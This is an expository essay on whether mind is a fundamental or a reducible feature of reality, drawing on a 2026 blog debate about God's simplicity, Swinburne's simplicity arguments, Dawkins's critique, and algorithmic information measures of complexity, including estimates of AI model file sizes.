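# Is mind a basic ingredient of the world or something built from parts? Computational dualism and its critics

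## What does it mean to treat mind as a primitive?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether mind is a basic ingredient of the world or arises when things that do not think are arranged in the right way. Much in the philosophy of religion depends on the answer, since the God of most theists is a mind without a body. The answer also matters in the philosophy of mind, where a central puzzle is how a brain could give rise to thought and feeling. In August 2026, two bloggers discussed the question publicly.

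Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, debated the existence of God with the philosopher Richard Chappell. He divided the contents of the world into minds, physical stuff and abstract objects, and described God as "a mind without limit". He argued that this hypothesis is simple because it takes one fundamental kind of thing and puts no restriction on it, and that it therefore deserves a higher starting probability than a god with some particular assortment of powers and desires. On 19 August, Scott Alexander (2026) answered in *Why I'm Staying Out Of The Substack Religion Debate* that the argument depends on "computational dualism", his name for the view that something non-physical carries out cognition itself, and not only consciousness. He objected that the minds we know think with ordinary parts that had to come together piece by piece. Adelstein replied, and Alexander responded.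 The disagreement over dualism does not neatly match the one over God, since Chappell is also a dualist, as Adelstein remarked during the debate.

### Charge and heat

A primitive is something that a theory takes as basic and does not explain by anything else in the theory. Electric charge is an example that nobody fights over. An electron has a charge of about −1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, and physicists can work out in great detail what follows from that. Two small charged bodies at rest, with charges q₁ and q₂ and a distance r between them, push or pull on each other with a force

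F = k q₁q₂ / r²

where k is a constant that experimenters have measured. But if you ask what the electron's charge consists of, standard physics has no answer. The theory gives the amount of charge and the laws for what charge does, and the explanation stops there.

Some electric charges can be explained. A proton has a charge of +1, in units of the elementary charge, because it contains two up quarks with +2/3 each and one down quark with −1/3. But this explains charge by more charge, and leaves charge as a kind of property primitive. Similarly, someone might explain a large mind by the smaller minds inside it, but this would leave mind in general as basic as before.

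Heat, by contrast, was first treated as a primitive and later explained by the motion of atoms. In the late eighteenth century many chemists took it to be a weightless fluid called caloric that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. Nineteenth-century physicists found they could explain heat without the fluid. In a gas such as helium, the temperature T fixes the average energy of motion per atom, which is (3/2)k_B T, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Heat spreads because fast atoms collide with slow ones and pass energy on. Fast atoms also strike the walls of the container harder, which is why the pressure in a sealed tank rises when it warms. No single atom is hot, but a complete description of how the atoms are moving leaves no further fact about how hot the gas is.

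That is a reduction, an explanation of one thing wholly by the arrangement and behaviour of other things. The thing explained still exists, and a stove burns the hand just as it did when people believed in caloric. So someone who thinks that minds reduce to brains can still believe that minds exist, but denies that a complete list of the world's basic ingredients would include mind.

### Thinking and feeling

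The word "mind" covers at least two things, and much of the argument depends on distinguishing them. Cognition is what a mind does with information, such as perceiving, remembering, inferring, planning and calculating. Consciousness is felt experience, such as what it is like to feel pain or see the color red. A pocket calculator does a little cognition and presumably feels nothing, while a person with a migraine may feel a great deal and hardly reason at all. Healthy waking people nearly always have both, which is probably why we have usually used one word for them.

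The reasons for treating consciousness as basic may not apply to cognition. Suppose neuroscientists could list every nerve cell that fires when you look at a ripe tomato. Many philosophers think the list would still leave out what the red looks like to you, and some conclude that experience is a further ingredient of the world. No similar argument seems to work for arithmetic. Once an engineer has shown how a circuit adds two digits and carries the one, nothing about the adding is left to explain. A theorist can therefore take consciousness as a primitive and still expect an ordinary mechanical explanation of inference and memory.

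Alexander leaves room for this combination. He suspects that consciousness doesn't need any exotic stuff, but says he may be wrong, and he rests his case only on computation. Non-dualists can also separate the two. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. If he is right, a machine might reason as well as any person and have no experience. The opposite view, that cognition is primitive and consciousness can be explained, is possible in principle but has hardly any defenders.

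Consciousness alone would not be enough for Adelstein's purposes, because the God of his hypothesis must know everything and choose what is good, which requires cognition.

### The main positions

Substance dualism is the view that a mind or soul is a thing distinct from the body. René Descartes gave it its classic form in the seventeenth century, describing the body as extended in space and the mind as a thinking thing without size or shape. Its best-known critic is the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who in 1949 called it the doctrine of the ghost in the machine. Ryle thought it rested on a category mistake, like that of a visitor who has seen all the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the university is. On his account, talk about someone's mind is talk about what that person does and is disposed to do, not about a second thing inside that does it. In *The God in the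 Machine*, Boissonneault (2026) extends the complaint from people to the universe, where the ghost becomes a God with a mind who operates behind the scenes. This extension needs more argument than the original, because Ryle could point to a living body whose behaviour we were already describing when we spoke of a mind, while a theist is knowingly proposing a new being.

Property dualists do without a separate soul. They believe that everything is physical, but that some physical things also have mental properties that their physical properties do not explain. On this view, you could know everything about a brain's mass, temperature and electrical signals and still not know why it has experiences. Most property dualists make this claim about consciousness, not cognition.

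Panpsychists hold that the basic constituents of matter have something mental, usually a very faint form of experience. They do not normally claim that electrons have complex mental states such as opinions. Idealists go further and hold that only mind is basic, so the physical reduces to the mental. George Berkeley, writing in the early eighteenth century, held that a table is a collection of ideas in the minds that perceive it, including God's.

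Physicalism is the view that everything, including minds, is physical or fixed by what is physical. If it is true, a particle-for-particle copy of our world would have to contain all the same thoughts and headaches. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what it does, not what it is made of. On this view, pain is whatever state tends to result from injury and produces wincing and a wish for it to stop. Nerve cells can fill that role, and in principle silicon might too. A soul might also fill it, if souls existed, so functionalism does not strictly entail physicalism, although most functionalists are physicalists. Someone can also be a functionalist about belief and memory but a dualist about experience.

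People disagree about how much religion depends on mind being a primitive. Taliaferro, in *Mind and Consciousness*, an encyclopaedia article on Christian thought, notes that recent critics tie the credibility of theism to the plausibility of dualism. He also lists Christian accounts of human nature that do without a separable soul, among them materialism and hylomorphism, in which the soul is the form of the living body. A Christian can therefore hold that human minds are entirely physical, though it is harder to treat God's mind that way. *Theism, Dualism, and Webs of Belief*, an essay on the blog Cognitive Wonderland, illustrates the connection between theism and dualism by describing God as "sort of a mega-soul". Anyone who already believes in souls can consider an immaterial mind as a possible explanation for the universe, and knows roughly what minds are good at, namely designing and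 causing things. Someone who does not believe in souls would first have to accept a new kind of thing.

### Is a basic mind supernatural?

In January 2007, the historian Richard Carrier proposed defining the supernatural in these terms. Naturalism, in his sense, is true if every mental thing is entirely caused by fundamentally nonmental things and depends on them for its existence. Supernaturalism is true if at least some mental things cannot be reduced in this way. He was arguing against judges and scientists who equate "supernatural" with "untestable", which he thought fits badly with how people use the word. Nobody, he argued, would call the mechanics underlying quantum phenomena supernatural, even if they could never be observed. But if he woke up able to move objects by willing it, everyone would call the power supernatural, even though laboratories could measure it.

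Carrier classifies a being as natural or supernatural by whether its mental powers are primitive, regardless of what it is made of or where it lives. Some Stoics of the Roman era believed in a god with a body of very fine matter, pneuma, which spreads through the whole universe. Carrier imagines a version in which this matter senses everything because it touches everything, and also stores the god's thoughts as a brain would. If the thoughts come wholly from mindless particles acting on one another, he counts the god as a natural being, however vast and powerful. For naturalism to be true, the god's origin would have to be mindless too. He treats ghosts the same way. A soul that floats free of the corpse and thinks by means of its own working parts would be a strange natural object, while a soul that has thoughts with nothing inside it producing them would be supernatural.

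Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and reasoning, adopted the definition and called it by far the best he had heard. He imagines a dryad, a tree spirit who speaks English and pleads for her tree. If a microscope showed that she was made of parts like quarks and electrons, which move but don't want anything, he expects that we would soon think of her as ordinary. He then applies the definition to the dispute over teaching creationism. He thinks it is a mistake to argue that creationism should be kept out of science classes because science deals only with the natural. For any irreducible God that a creationist proposes, one can describe a powerful alien, made of parts, who would have done the same things and left the same traces, so evidence can count against the claim in the normal way.

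He also makes a bolder claim, that the idea of an irreducible mind is confused because a brain made of simple interacting parts can only build models out of simple interacting parts. This seems too strong. Physicists predict how charge behaves without breaking it into parts, so a thing can be irreducible and still be modeled. His own summary is narrower and more plausible. He describes reductionism as disbelief in "fundamentally complicated things", and on that view the problem with a basic mind would be its complexity.

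The main objection to Carrier's definition is that it is too broad. David Chalmers, the best-known property dualist, proposed in the 1990s that consciousness is a fundamental feature of the world, tied to physical processes by laws of its own. He modeled this on electromagnetism, which nineteenth-century physicists failed to explain mechanically, so they added charge and its laws to the list of basic things. Chalmers wanted to add experience and its laws in the same way, leaving physics as it is, and he calls the view naturalistic dualism. But Carrier, in a later statement of the definition, counts a thing as supernatural if it depends on even one "irreducibly mental property", and Chalmers thinks a conscious person has such a property. *Naturalism Defined* (2010), a post on the blog Specter of Reason, raises this case against Carrier, along with a second one. A follower of Ryle thinks that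 mental states are dispositions and not events in a causal chain, and so would deny that nonmental things cause them, without believing in anything supernatural.

Carrier could accept the result and call Chalmers a supernaturalist, but the case would then count against him by his own test. He has said that a definition ought to track what people mean by a word, and few people who speak of the supernatural mean a regular, law-bound link between brain states and feelings. *Naturalism Defined* instead defines naturalism as the view that science can describe all the causes there are, which allows Chalmers to be a naturalist. Whatever science came to describe would be natural, including Carrier's Jedi once somebody worked out the rules, so no discovery could ever count against naturalism. The paper accepts that naturalism is therefore true by definition. Mike Brock (2026), in *Materialism Cannot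 Be True*, rejects both materialism and the supernatural, which he defines as a second order of being that intrudes on nature and overrides its regularities. That definition would cover a God who works miracles but not the link Chalmers proposes.

Choosing one definition seems unnecessary. Carrier's is useful because it focuses on whether anything mental is basic, a question that can be posed without the word "supernatural". Its weakness is that it groups Chalmers with the traditional theist, although Chalmers needs only experience to be basic and the theist also needs knowledge and will to be basic.

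### Basic and cheap

Even if something mental is basic, a theory that assumes it may take a long time to state. Charge is basic, and a few numbers and a short set of laws cover it. But imagine a physics in which one kind of fundamental particle carried the full text of an encyclopaedia as a brute fact. The text would be a primitive of that theory, and anyone stating the theory would have to write out the whole encyclopaedia. On the other hand, if brief physical laws and a few billion years are enough to produce animals that think, then minds are not basic, and a theory needs only those laws to account for them.

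Adelstein's argument requires both that mind is basic and that positing a mind is a simple assumption, even when that mind already knows everything. A critic could grant that mind is basic and still dispute how simple the assumption is.

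## Why would anyone count a mind as a simple thing to assume?

Richard Swinburne, the Oxford philosopher who has done most to defend the claim that God is simple, argues that God is the simplest thing that could explain the universe. Most people probably find this strange because they think of everything God would have to know and do. Swinburne's argument begins with ordinary human action.

### Persons as explanations

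In *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe* (2010), Swinburne separates two kinds of explanation. An inanimate explanation cites a starting condition and a law. For example, a piece of iron expanded because someone heated it, and all iron expands when heated. A personal explanation cites a person and their powers, beliefs and purposes. For example, a student's hand went up because she was able to raise it, wanted the teacher's attention and believed raising her hand would get it. We explain people's actions this way every day, mostly without knowing anything about their nerves and muscles.

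Swinburne allows that something inanimate may explain why a person has a belief or purpose. But he thinks explanation can also stop at a person, and he describes belief as "too primitive to be defined". A physicalist would say that the student's wanting and believing are real, but that mentioning them is a short way of describing what her brain does. So Swinburne takes a side early on about whether mind is basic.

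### Measuring simplicity

Swinburne thinks a hypothesis is more probable if it leads us to expect the evidence, fits with what else we know, is simple, and is narrow in scope. A theory of why there is a universe covers nearly everything, so there is little other knowledge for it to fit with, and its rivals are just as broad. So if two such theories predict the evidence equally well, the simpler one is more probable. Simplicity also largely determines their intrinsic probability, meaning how likely each one is before we consider any evidence.

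Suppose a librarian finds three pages of what seems to be one philosophical argument, all in similar handwriting. One person may have written them, or three philosophers with similar handwriting may have each written out the same argument independently, with only a different page of each copy surviving. Both explanations account for the pages, but we believe the first because it is simpler.

In Swinburne's account, a theory is simpler if it assumes fewer things and fewer kinds of things, gives them fewer properties, and relates those properties by simpler mathematics. He also prefers properties that we know from experience. He counts one mathematical idea as simpler than another if you can understand the first without the second but not the second without the first, so multiplication is simpler than raising to a power. In Newton's law, gravity weakens with distance as 1/r². A law with the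 exponent 2.00000000001 would fit the measurements just as well, but no physicist takes it seriously.

Swinburne then applies this to persons. Any person must live for some length of time, have some power, hold some true beliefs and have some choice about what to do. A theory that includes a person should specify how much of each the person has, and Swinburne thinks the simplest answer is that none of them has a limit. Everyone understands "no limit", whereas a lifespan of exactly 61,204 years would require the theory to include a particular number.

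Swinburne also shortens the list by deriving some of God's properties from others. He argues that someone who can bring about anything possible must know what the possibilities are. You can't choose to start a third world war without knowing that there have been two, or choose to make a prime number of planets greater than seven without knowing that there is such a prime. He therefore derives knowledge of the past and of all necessary truths from power, and he counts the basic moral truths as necessary. He defines perfect freedom as the absence of desires that compete with reason. Goodness then follows, because someone who knows what is best, feels the pull of it and has no contrary desire will do it. This leaves a God who has one essential property, everlasting omnipotence, and who lacks any desire that competes with reason. This God is slightly unorthodox, since he does not know in advance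 what he will freely choose. Swinburne accepts that because he thinks a God who foresaw all his own choices could not be free.

### Infinite amounts and universal laws

Miller (2016), in *Is theism a simple hypothesis?*, quotes Swinburne's comparison with physics, in which he says it is simpler to suppose that a particle has zero mass or infinite velocity than that it has a mass of 0.34127 units or a velocity of 301,000 kilometres per second. Swinburne adds that medieval thinkers assumed light travels infinitely fast, and Newton assumed the same of gravity, although a very large finite speed would have fitted the evidence about as well.

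Miller is sympathetic, but he also collects objections. Jeremy Gwiazda pointed out that we can understand a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, without understanding infinity, so Swinburne's own test does not make infinity the simpler of the two. M. C. Bradley noted that infinite power also raises the question of why it isn't finite. Miller adds that there are infinitely many sizes of infinity, and that it is hard to say which would measure God's knowledge.

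The historical examples are not encouraging either. Light and gravity turned out to have a finite speed. Miller adds the age of the universe, which scientists almost unanimously thought infinite until evidence of a beginning emerged in the twentieth century. He replies that the preference only had to be reasonable at the time. This is fair, but we should probably trust a rule for guessing less if several of the answers it recommends turn out wrong. His other example, the unlimited range of gravity and electromagnetism, has held up better.

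Miller's main argument does without infinity. Let h₀ be the hypothesis that all protons have a charge of +1, and h₁ the hypothesis that all protons except one do. The evidence e is that every proton physicists have examined has a charge of +1. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, gives

P(h₀|e) / P(h₁|e) = [P(e|h₀) / P(e|h₁)] × [P(h₀) / P(h₁)]

If h₀ is true, then e is certain. If h₁ is true, and physicists have examined m randomly chosen protons out of the N that exist, the chance that they have missed the one exception is 1 − m/N. Since N is around 10⁸⁰ in the observable universe alone, this chance is also almost exactly 1. So the evidence hardly favours h₀ over h₁. Yet physicists are confident of h₀, so they must have considered it far more probable from the start. Miller thinks they even rate it as more probable than all the hypotheses with one or more exceptions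 combined.

Miller uses this to answer Mark Wynn, who had argued that some limited designer or other is more likely than an unlimited one, because there is only one way to know and do everything but endless ways to fall short. For example, a god might be able to do anything except scratch his left ear, or anything except scratch his nose. Miller replies that any one of the protons could have been the odd one out, and this does not lead us to expect an odd one.

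The argument seems to work against the god who can't scratch his ear, but it does much less to show that God is simple. The law about protons is simple because they all have the same charge, so one number covers them all. But a mind that knows everything has to distinguish every truth from every falsehood, and the truths are all different. Also, Miller compares God with lesser gods, while an atheist is not proposing an exception to anything.

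A similar problem affects one of Swinburne's analogies. He compares God's power and knowledge to the way the smallest particle, in Newton's theory, attracts and responds to every other body in the universe. But at any moment the pulls on the particle add up to a single force with one strength and one direction, and countless different arrangements of stars would produce the same force. Because the particle would respond identically to all these arrangements, its sensitivity to every star falls far short of knowing where the stars are.

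Poston (2020), in *The intrinsic probability of grand explanatory theories*, tries to give God a decent starting probability without appealing to simplicity. He doubts that familiar properties make a theory likelier to be true, though they may make it easier to check, and he notes that favoring them would count against God, whom nobody can observe. He proposes instead that an ultimate theory should leave no finite limit unexplained. There are no people a hundred feet tall, partly because a heart strong enough to pump blood that far would damage other organs. Physicists likewise look for a deeper reason when they find that a constant of nature has a particular value. An ultimate theory has nothing beneath it, so a limit in it could never be explained.

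Poston thinks three views pass this test: theism; many-worlds atheism, on which every possibility is realised in some world; and axiarchism, the view that the universe exists because it is good that it should. Although he calls his paper a friendly amendment to Swinburne's project, he considers theism only as likely as many-worlds atheism before taking the evidence into account.

His test is also rather strict. He dismisses a single eternal universe because the strength of the strong nuclear force would be a brute fact in it. Yet he assumes that theism leaves God's existence unexplained, and it is not obvious why an unexplained being should be more acceptable than an unexplained number. Paul Draper would give theism a lower probability. He considers it equally likely that the mental world produced the physical one and that the physical produced the mental, but points out that theism is only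 one very specific version of the first view. Poston replies that the other versions, with their limited minds, are too arbitrary to take much probability away from theism.

### Adelstein's version

Adelstein's argument in the 2026 debate is close to Swinburne's but depends more openly on dualism. Set out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Minds are among the fundamental things in the world and do not reduce to anything non-mental.
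2. A theory on which a fundamental thing exists without limit is simpler than one on which it has some arbitrary limit.
3. God is a mind that exists without limit.
4. Nothing restricts the power or knowledge of such a mind.
5. Nothing interferes with its reasoning either, so it is always motivated to do the right thing.
6. Therefore one simple assumption gives us a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and good.

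He follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in the step to goodness. Parfit thought that there are objective reasons for acting and that a fully rational being would respond to them.

Adelstein earlier took perfection, or unlimited goodness, as the one basic thing instead of mind. He did so in *Theism Isn't So Crazy*, a post on the forum LessWrong from when he was about evenly split on God's existence. He concedes that theism "doesn't do that well" if simplicity depends on the length of a mathematical description. But because nobody agrees on how to measure simplicity, he spreads his confidence over several methods and gives theism a starting probability of perhaps 1 per cent. The philosopher Michael Huemer also says that nobody has a good general account of how to assign such probabilities.

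Starting with a perfect being makes it easy to see why that being would know things, but it is hard to see perfection as one of the ingredients we already find in the world. Starting with a mind avoids that problem, because minds are plainly in the world already, but it takes more work to show that an unlimited mind would know everything.

### Starships and infinite universes

Alexander objects that a limit is a lack of some ability, so removing limits means adding abilities. If removing limits made things simpler, a starship would be easier to make than a biplane, and factories would have to spend thousands of hours adding constraints to limitless aircraft to make a few biplanes.

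One of Alexander's readers pointed out that being easy to build is different from being easy to specify. "A sphere" is a simpler description than "a small sphere", regardless of how hard either is to make. Alexander agreed in a follow-up on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and restated the objection in terms of the length of a complete blueprint.

The same follow-up quotes Adelstein's reply, which compares the theory that the universe is infinite with the theory that it is exactly 10 quintillion metres across. The infinite universe contains more, but the theory is simpler. Adelstein refers to a post by the philosopher Dustin Crummett on when a limit counts against a theory, and mentions two factors. A limit counts against a theory when the shortest way to describe the thing is to describe it without limits and then add one. For example, the shortest way to describe a being who knows every fact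 but one is to say that it knows everything and then name the exception. A limit also counts against a theory when it is arbitrary, since we can ask why the being is ignorant of this fact and not another. Alexander accepts Adelstein's related example that "every possible world exists" is a simpler theory than "every possible world exists except one".

So removing a limit sometimes makes a theory simpler and sometimes doesn't. Suppose that gravity followed Newton's law up to some distance R and then stopped:

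F = Gm₁m₂ / r² when r ≤ R
F = 0 when r > R

If we delete the second line and the number R, the law is shorter and every body can attract more things than before. So greater capacity does not always require greater complexity. But a pocket calculator that can add and cannot find square roots is different. Its design has no line forbidding square roots that an engineer could delete, so the engineer has to add something to remove the limit.

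The abilities of an aircraft, like those of a calculator, have to be built in. Adelstein's argument requires minds to be more like space or gravity, with ignorance and weakness added as restrictions. The minds we know do not seem to work that way. A child who can't speak Finnish lacks the ability because she never learned it, not because a restriction was added to her mind. Adelstein is surely right that "knows every fact but one" is a more complex assumption than "knows every fact", but both might still be very complex.

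Alexander says in a footnote that he treats "complex" and "capable" as if they went together. He thinks this is reasonable for things that were designed or evolved, because neither design nor natural selection usually adds complexity without some benefit. A theist can reply that God is neither designed nor evolved. Alexander answers that it would still be a weird coincidence if the most capable being were also the simplest.

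Adelstein has a fallback that does not require him to be sure of any of this. There are many proposals about how God could be simple. If there is at least a 1 per cent chance that one of them works, and on that proposal God has an intrinsic probability of at least 1 per cent, then the overall figure is at least

0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

This probability is low, but strong evidence could raise it a lot. Alexander responds that we could explain quantum gravity with magical gremlins and stipulate that the gremlins are perfectly simple. The multiplication is fine, but the first 1 per cent needs some support, because otherwise we could assign the same 1 per cent to the gremlins. Adelstein supports it by arguing that minds, unlike gremlins, are already among the world's fundamental things, so the fallback still depends on dualism.

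### Does "unlimited" mean all-knowing?

Even if minds are fundamental, an unlimited one might have infinitely intense experience and know nothing in particular. Adelstein agrees that this step is "the shakiest", but argues that anything a mind doesn't know lies outside its awareness, which makes the mind limited. A mind is also limited if it can't bring about what it wishes for. Alexander thinks this only sounds right because the word "mind" already suggests thinking. If we call the basic thing "consciousness" instead, then perhaps an unlimited consciousness could think if it wanted to, and could also paint the Taj Mahal pink, but we have no reason to expect it to want either.

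A further difficulty is that a mind can be unlimited only in particular respects, and a theist has to choose them. Unlimited experience, for example, might include every possible agony. Swinburne gives God maximum power but no non-rational desires, because he regards such desires as complications. Someone else could describe the lack of a desire as a limit on what a mind can want.

Miller discusses a similar problem about whether to measure power or the lack of it, and compares it to a well-known puzzle about probability. Suppose a factory makes cubes of random size with sides up to 1 cm. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides under half a centimetre. If every face area is equally likely, only a quarter do, and if every volume is equally likely, an eighth do. The usual response is that some ways of measuring are more natural than others. Perhaps power, knowledge and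 freedom are the natural scales for a mind, but this needs its own argument.

Worldview Design's *The Argument from Arbitrary Limits for God Defended* considers a possible first state that has no boundaries in space or time and no moral properties. It replies that any imperfection is a limit on value, and that something with the greatest possible causal power could produce thoughts and would, in that respect, have the capacities of a mind. But a thing can have the power to produce thoughts without itself thinking. If physicalists are right, clouds of hydrogen had this power, because they eventually gave rise to thinking creatures.

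Swinburne argues more carefully, because he begins with the power to act intentionally. Still, his definition of omnipotence already includes much of the knowledge he derives from it. For him, an omnipotent person is consciously aware of every state of affairs that anyone could bring about, and succeeds in bringing about whichever he chooses. Omnipotence in this sense may be one property, but it includes a vast amount of knowledge.

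His derivation of goodness assumes that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves. David Hume held that no belief moves anyone without a desire. If Hume was right, a being with complete knowledge and no non-rational desires might do nothing at all. Poston acknowledges that the derivation needs this assumption about motivation, but argues that needing it does not make theism less probable, because the assumption is necessarily true if it is true at all. But someone who is unsure whether the assumption is true should be equally unsure whether goodness follows from power.

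### Does a designer have to be complex?

The biologist Richard Dawkins thinks that God would be complex, not simple. He wrote a scathing review of one of Swinburne's books in 1996 and debated him on the question in June 2023, as the blog Why Evolution Is True recounts in *Richard Dawkins on the “simplicity” of God* (2023). His best-known argument is the Ultimate Boeing 747 gambit, as he calls it in *The God Delusion* (2006). The astronomer Fred Hoyle had reportedly likened the chance origin of life to a hurricane blowing through a scrapyard and assembling a Boeing 747. Dawkins replied that God would be even less likely than the aeroplane.

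Wielenberg (2009), in *Dawkins's Gambit, Hume's Aroma, and God's Simplicity*, reconstructs Dawkins's argument against the existence of God. Theists say that God designed all the complex things in nature and that nothing outside God explains God. Dawkins claims that a designer must be at least as complex as what it designs, and that anything so complex is very unlikely to exist without an outside explanation. He concludes that God is very unlikely to exist.

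The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that Dawkins's argument would work against a designer with a super-body and a super-brain, but that nobody uses "God" to mean a chance arrangement of atoms. Gregory Ganssle suggested that Dawkins must mean a complex mental structure. He also argued that God, if he exists, exists necessarily, and so never came into being by chance. Wielenberg agrees that the argument fails against the God of traditional monotheism, and complains that Dawkins offers little support for the claim that a designer must be as complex as its design. But he points out that if a complex mind can exist necessarily, perhaps the physical universe can too, as a character in Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* suggests, and then we would not need to assume the mind.

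Complex things do not always need causes at least as complex. Dawkins knows this, having spent much of his career explaining how natural selection builds complex animals from simple beginnings. A blind process like natural selection need not contain any plan, but someone who plans a house in detail must have the details in mind. Another of Hume's characters, Philo, sees no ground for supposing that God formed a plan of the world as an architect forms the plan of a house in his head. He says that a world of ideas arranged like the material world would need a cause as much as the material world does.

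Swinburne responds by denying that God's beliefs are separate items inside God. He suggests that God's knowledge is a single state covering the whole universe, like the fused state in which we acquire innumerable beliefs at once when we look out of a window. Only later do we pick out one of them, such as that there is a tree outside, and put it into words. This may describe well what it is like to take in a view, but fusing the details together does not reduce how many there are. A photograph of a forest is also a single thing, and it still has to differ from the photographs of all other forests.

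### Parts and capacities

Theologians called God simple long before anyone discussed the intrinsic probability of theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Simplicity* traces the doctrine to Augustine, Anselm and Aquinas, who held that God has no parts, not even metaphysical ones. For later medieval thinkers, in Swinburne's account, this meant that God's essential properties are all identical with one another and with God. Swinburne's own claim is a little weaker. He agrees that God has no parts, but he focuses mainly on how few properties a theory must attribute to God.

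Having few parts and having few capacities are different things. A heap of sand has many parts and can do very little. An electron has no known parts, and its capacities are also few. Theists believe in a being with no parts and unlimited capacities. Dawkins tends to assume that something so capable must be elaborately constructed, which does not follow without further argument. But a thing without parts isn't necessarily a simple thing to assume, because a theory that included the imaginary particle that carries an encyclopaedia would be just as long even if the particle had no parts.

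Swinburne would say that God differs from this particle because all of God's capacities follow from one property, so the theory need not list them separately. Poston remarks that Euclid's axioms are short, yet a vast number of theorems follow from them. The comparison works if "able to do anything" is a single idea, as basic as charge. If the phrase abbreviates a long list of separate abilities, the whole list still counts against the theory's simplicity.

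## How much information does it take to specify a mind?

Swinburne measures simplicity by counting what a theory assumes, and people disagree about how to count. Alexander prefers a measure from algorithmic information theory, a field that Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s. On this measure, the complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

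### Programs and probabilities

Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic information theory* compares two strings of 64 binary digits. One alternates 0 and 1, so "32 repetitions of '01'" describes it completely. The other begins 1100100001100001 and has no apparent pattern, so presumably the only way to convey it is to write it all out.

To make this exact, choose a reference machine U, which must be universal, meaning that with the right instructions it can imitate any other computer. The description length of x is then

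K_U(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program p with U(p) = x

Only the length of the program counts. It may run for a trillion years and use any amount of memory.

Solomonoff turned this into a rule for intrinsic probability. A hypothesis with description length K gets a starting weight of 2^(−K), the chance of writing its shortest program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. (The language must not let one valid program begin with another, or the weights could add up to more than 1.) Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the full version adds the weights of all the programs that give the same output, but that the shortest program's weight is usually a good guide to the total.

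Suppose hypothesis B takes 100 bits more than hypothesis A. Then

P(A) / P(B) = 2^(−K) / 2^(−(K+100)) = 2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30

A hundred bits is only about a dozen typed characters, so small differences in length matter a lot. B can still overtake A if it predicts the evidence better. If A treats a series of coin tosses as random and B correctly predicts every one, B gains a factor of two per toss and catches up after a hundred. But B gains nothing by simply storing the answers. In Yudkowsky's example, a coin lands HTTHHT. The theory that somebody fixed it to land exactly that way fits the result 64 times better than the theory that it is fair, but storing the six outcomes takes six bits, and the resulting penalty of a factor of 64 cancels the advantage.

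Yudkowsky (2021), in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, argues that longer programs must eventually be less probable because infinitely many possible complications have to share a finite amount of probability. For example, at most a thousand rival hypotheses can each have a probability of one in a thousand. One of his characters objects that any way of counting complications would give the same result, and the other more or less concedes this. The argument is sound, but it leaves open which language to use, and it allows some longer programs to be more probable than shorter ones when both are short. Theories about God and the laws of physics may well be short enough for these exceptions to matter.

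### Thor

In *Occam's Razor*, Yudkowsky applies the measure to a thunder god. "Thor was angry and threw a lightning bolt" is a short sentence, while Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, take years of mathematics to explain. In a programming language, Maxwell's equations have the shorter description. A basic simulation of them fits on a page or two. It divides space into a grid and repeatedly updates the fields at each point from those at neighbouring points. Nobody knows how to write a program for a being who gets angry, bears grudges and aims. The sentence about Thor is short only because the listener's brain already has the circuitry for anger, and the word "angry" points to it.

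He makes the same point about Robert Heinlein's joke that the simplest explanation of anything is that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. If you want to tell a friend that a sequence went 0101010101, blaming the witch doesn't shorten the message, because you still have to say that she made it go 0101010101. Explaining lightning by Thor has the same problem. Real lightning obeys Maxwell's equations, so a program in which Thor makes all the lightning has to include those equations, or something equivalent, as well as Thor.

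### The size of a file

Alexander applies this to God. "Mind without limits" is 19 characters long, but typing it into a computer does not produce a mind that can answer questions. He thinks the proper penalty for assuming a mind is the size of a file that could run one. He estimates a few hundred kilobytes for a nematode worm, about 100 megabytes for the early language model GPT-1, and about 10 terabytes for GPT-5. Since more capable minds seem to need bigger files, it would be odd if the most capable mind needed 19 bytes or fewer.

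His figures are of mixed quality. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections between them. Nine bits are enough to name a neuron, so a list of connections, with one byte for the strength of each, comes to

7,000 × (9 + 9 + 8) = 182,000 bits ≈ 23 kilobytes

A working simulation would also need to describe how each cell behaves, and a few hundred kilobytes seems a fair guess. GPT-1 has about 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. At the usual four bytes each, that is 468 megabytes, nearly five times his figure. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5, so his 10 terabytes is a guess. At two bytes per parameter, it would mean 5 trillion parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion, or 350 gigabytes, and Kimi K2, whose developers released its weights, has a trillion and takes up about a terabyte.

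These errors hardly affect the argument, but the trend is less regular than he suggests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 44 per cent in 2020. Four years later, the smallest version of Llama 3 scored about 67 per cent with a file of 16 gigabytes, less than a twentieth the size of GPT-3's. So capability depends on both the size of the file and how well the developers use the space.

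### "import Mind"

A programmer can put a line such as "import math" at the top of a program to use a library of functions that someone has already written. Alexander describes how a theist could argue that, if reality's own language includes a library called Mind, God can be specified in two lines, one that imports Mind and one that sets its limits to zero. As Alexander reads Adelstein, the same shortcut isn't available for starships because there is no library called Aircraft.

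As with his gremlins, Alexander thinks people could defend almost anything this way. Someone could say that a factory staffed by skilled German union labour made the universe, and that factories and Germans each take a single line to specify in their language. He also argues that if Mind could be imported, our brains would presumably do that instead of assembling it neuron by neuron.

The mathematics does limit how much a choice of language can matter. Let U and V be two universal machines. Because U is universal, there is a program that makes U behave like V, and you can place it in front of any program written for V. So U never needs more than the length of that translator on top of what V needs. Chaitin states this in *From Philosophy to Program Size* as a fixed number of extra bits. The same holds in the other direction, and if c is the length of the longer translator, then for every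 x

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

This is the invariance theorem. The constant c depends on the two machines but not on x. If x is a trillion bits long and c is a few thousand, you can ignore c.

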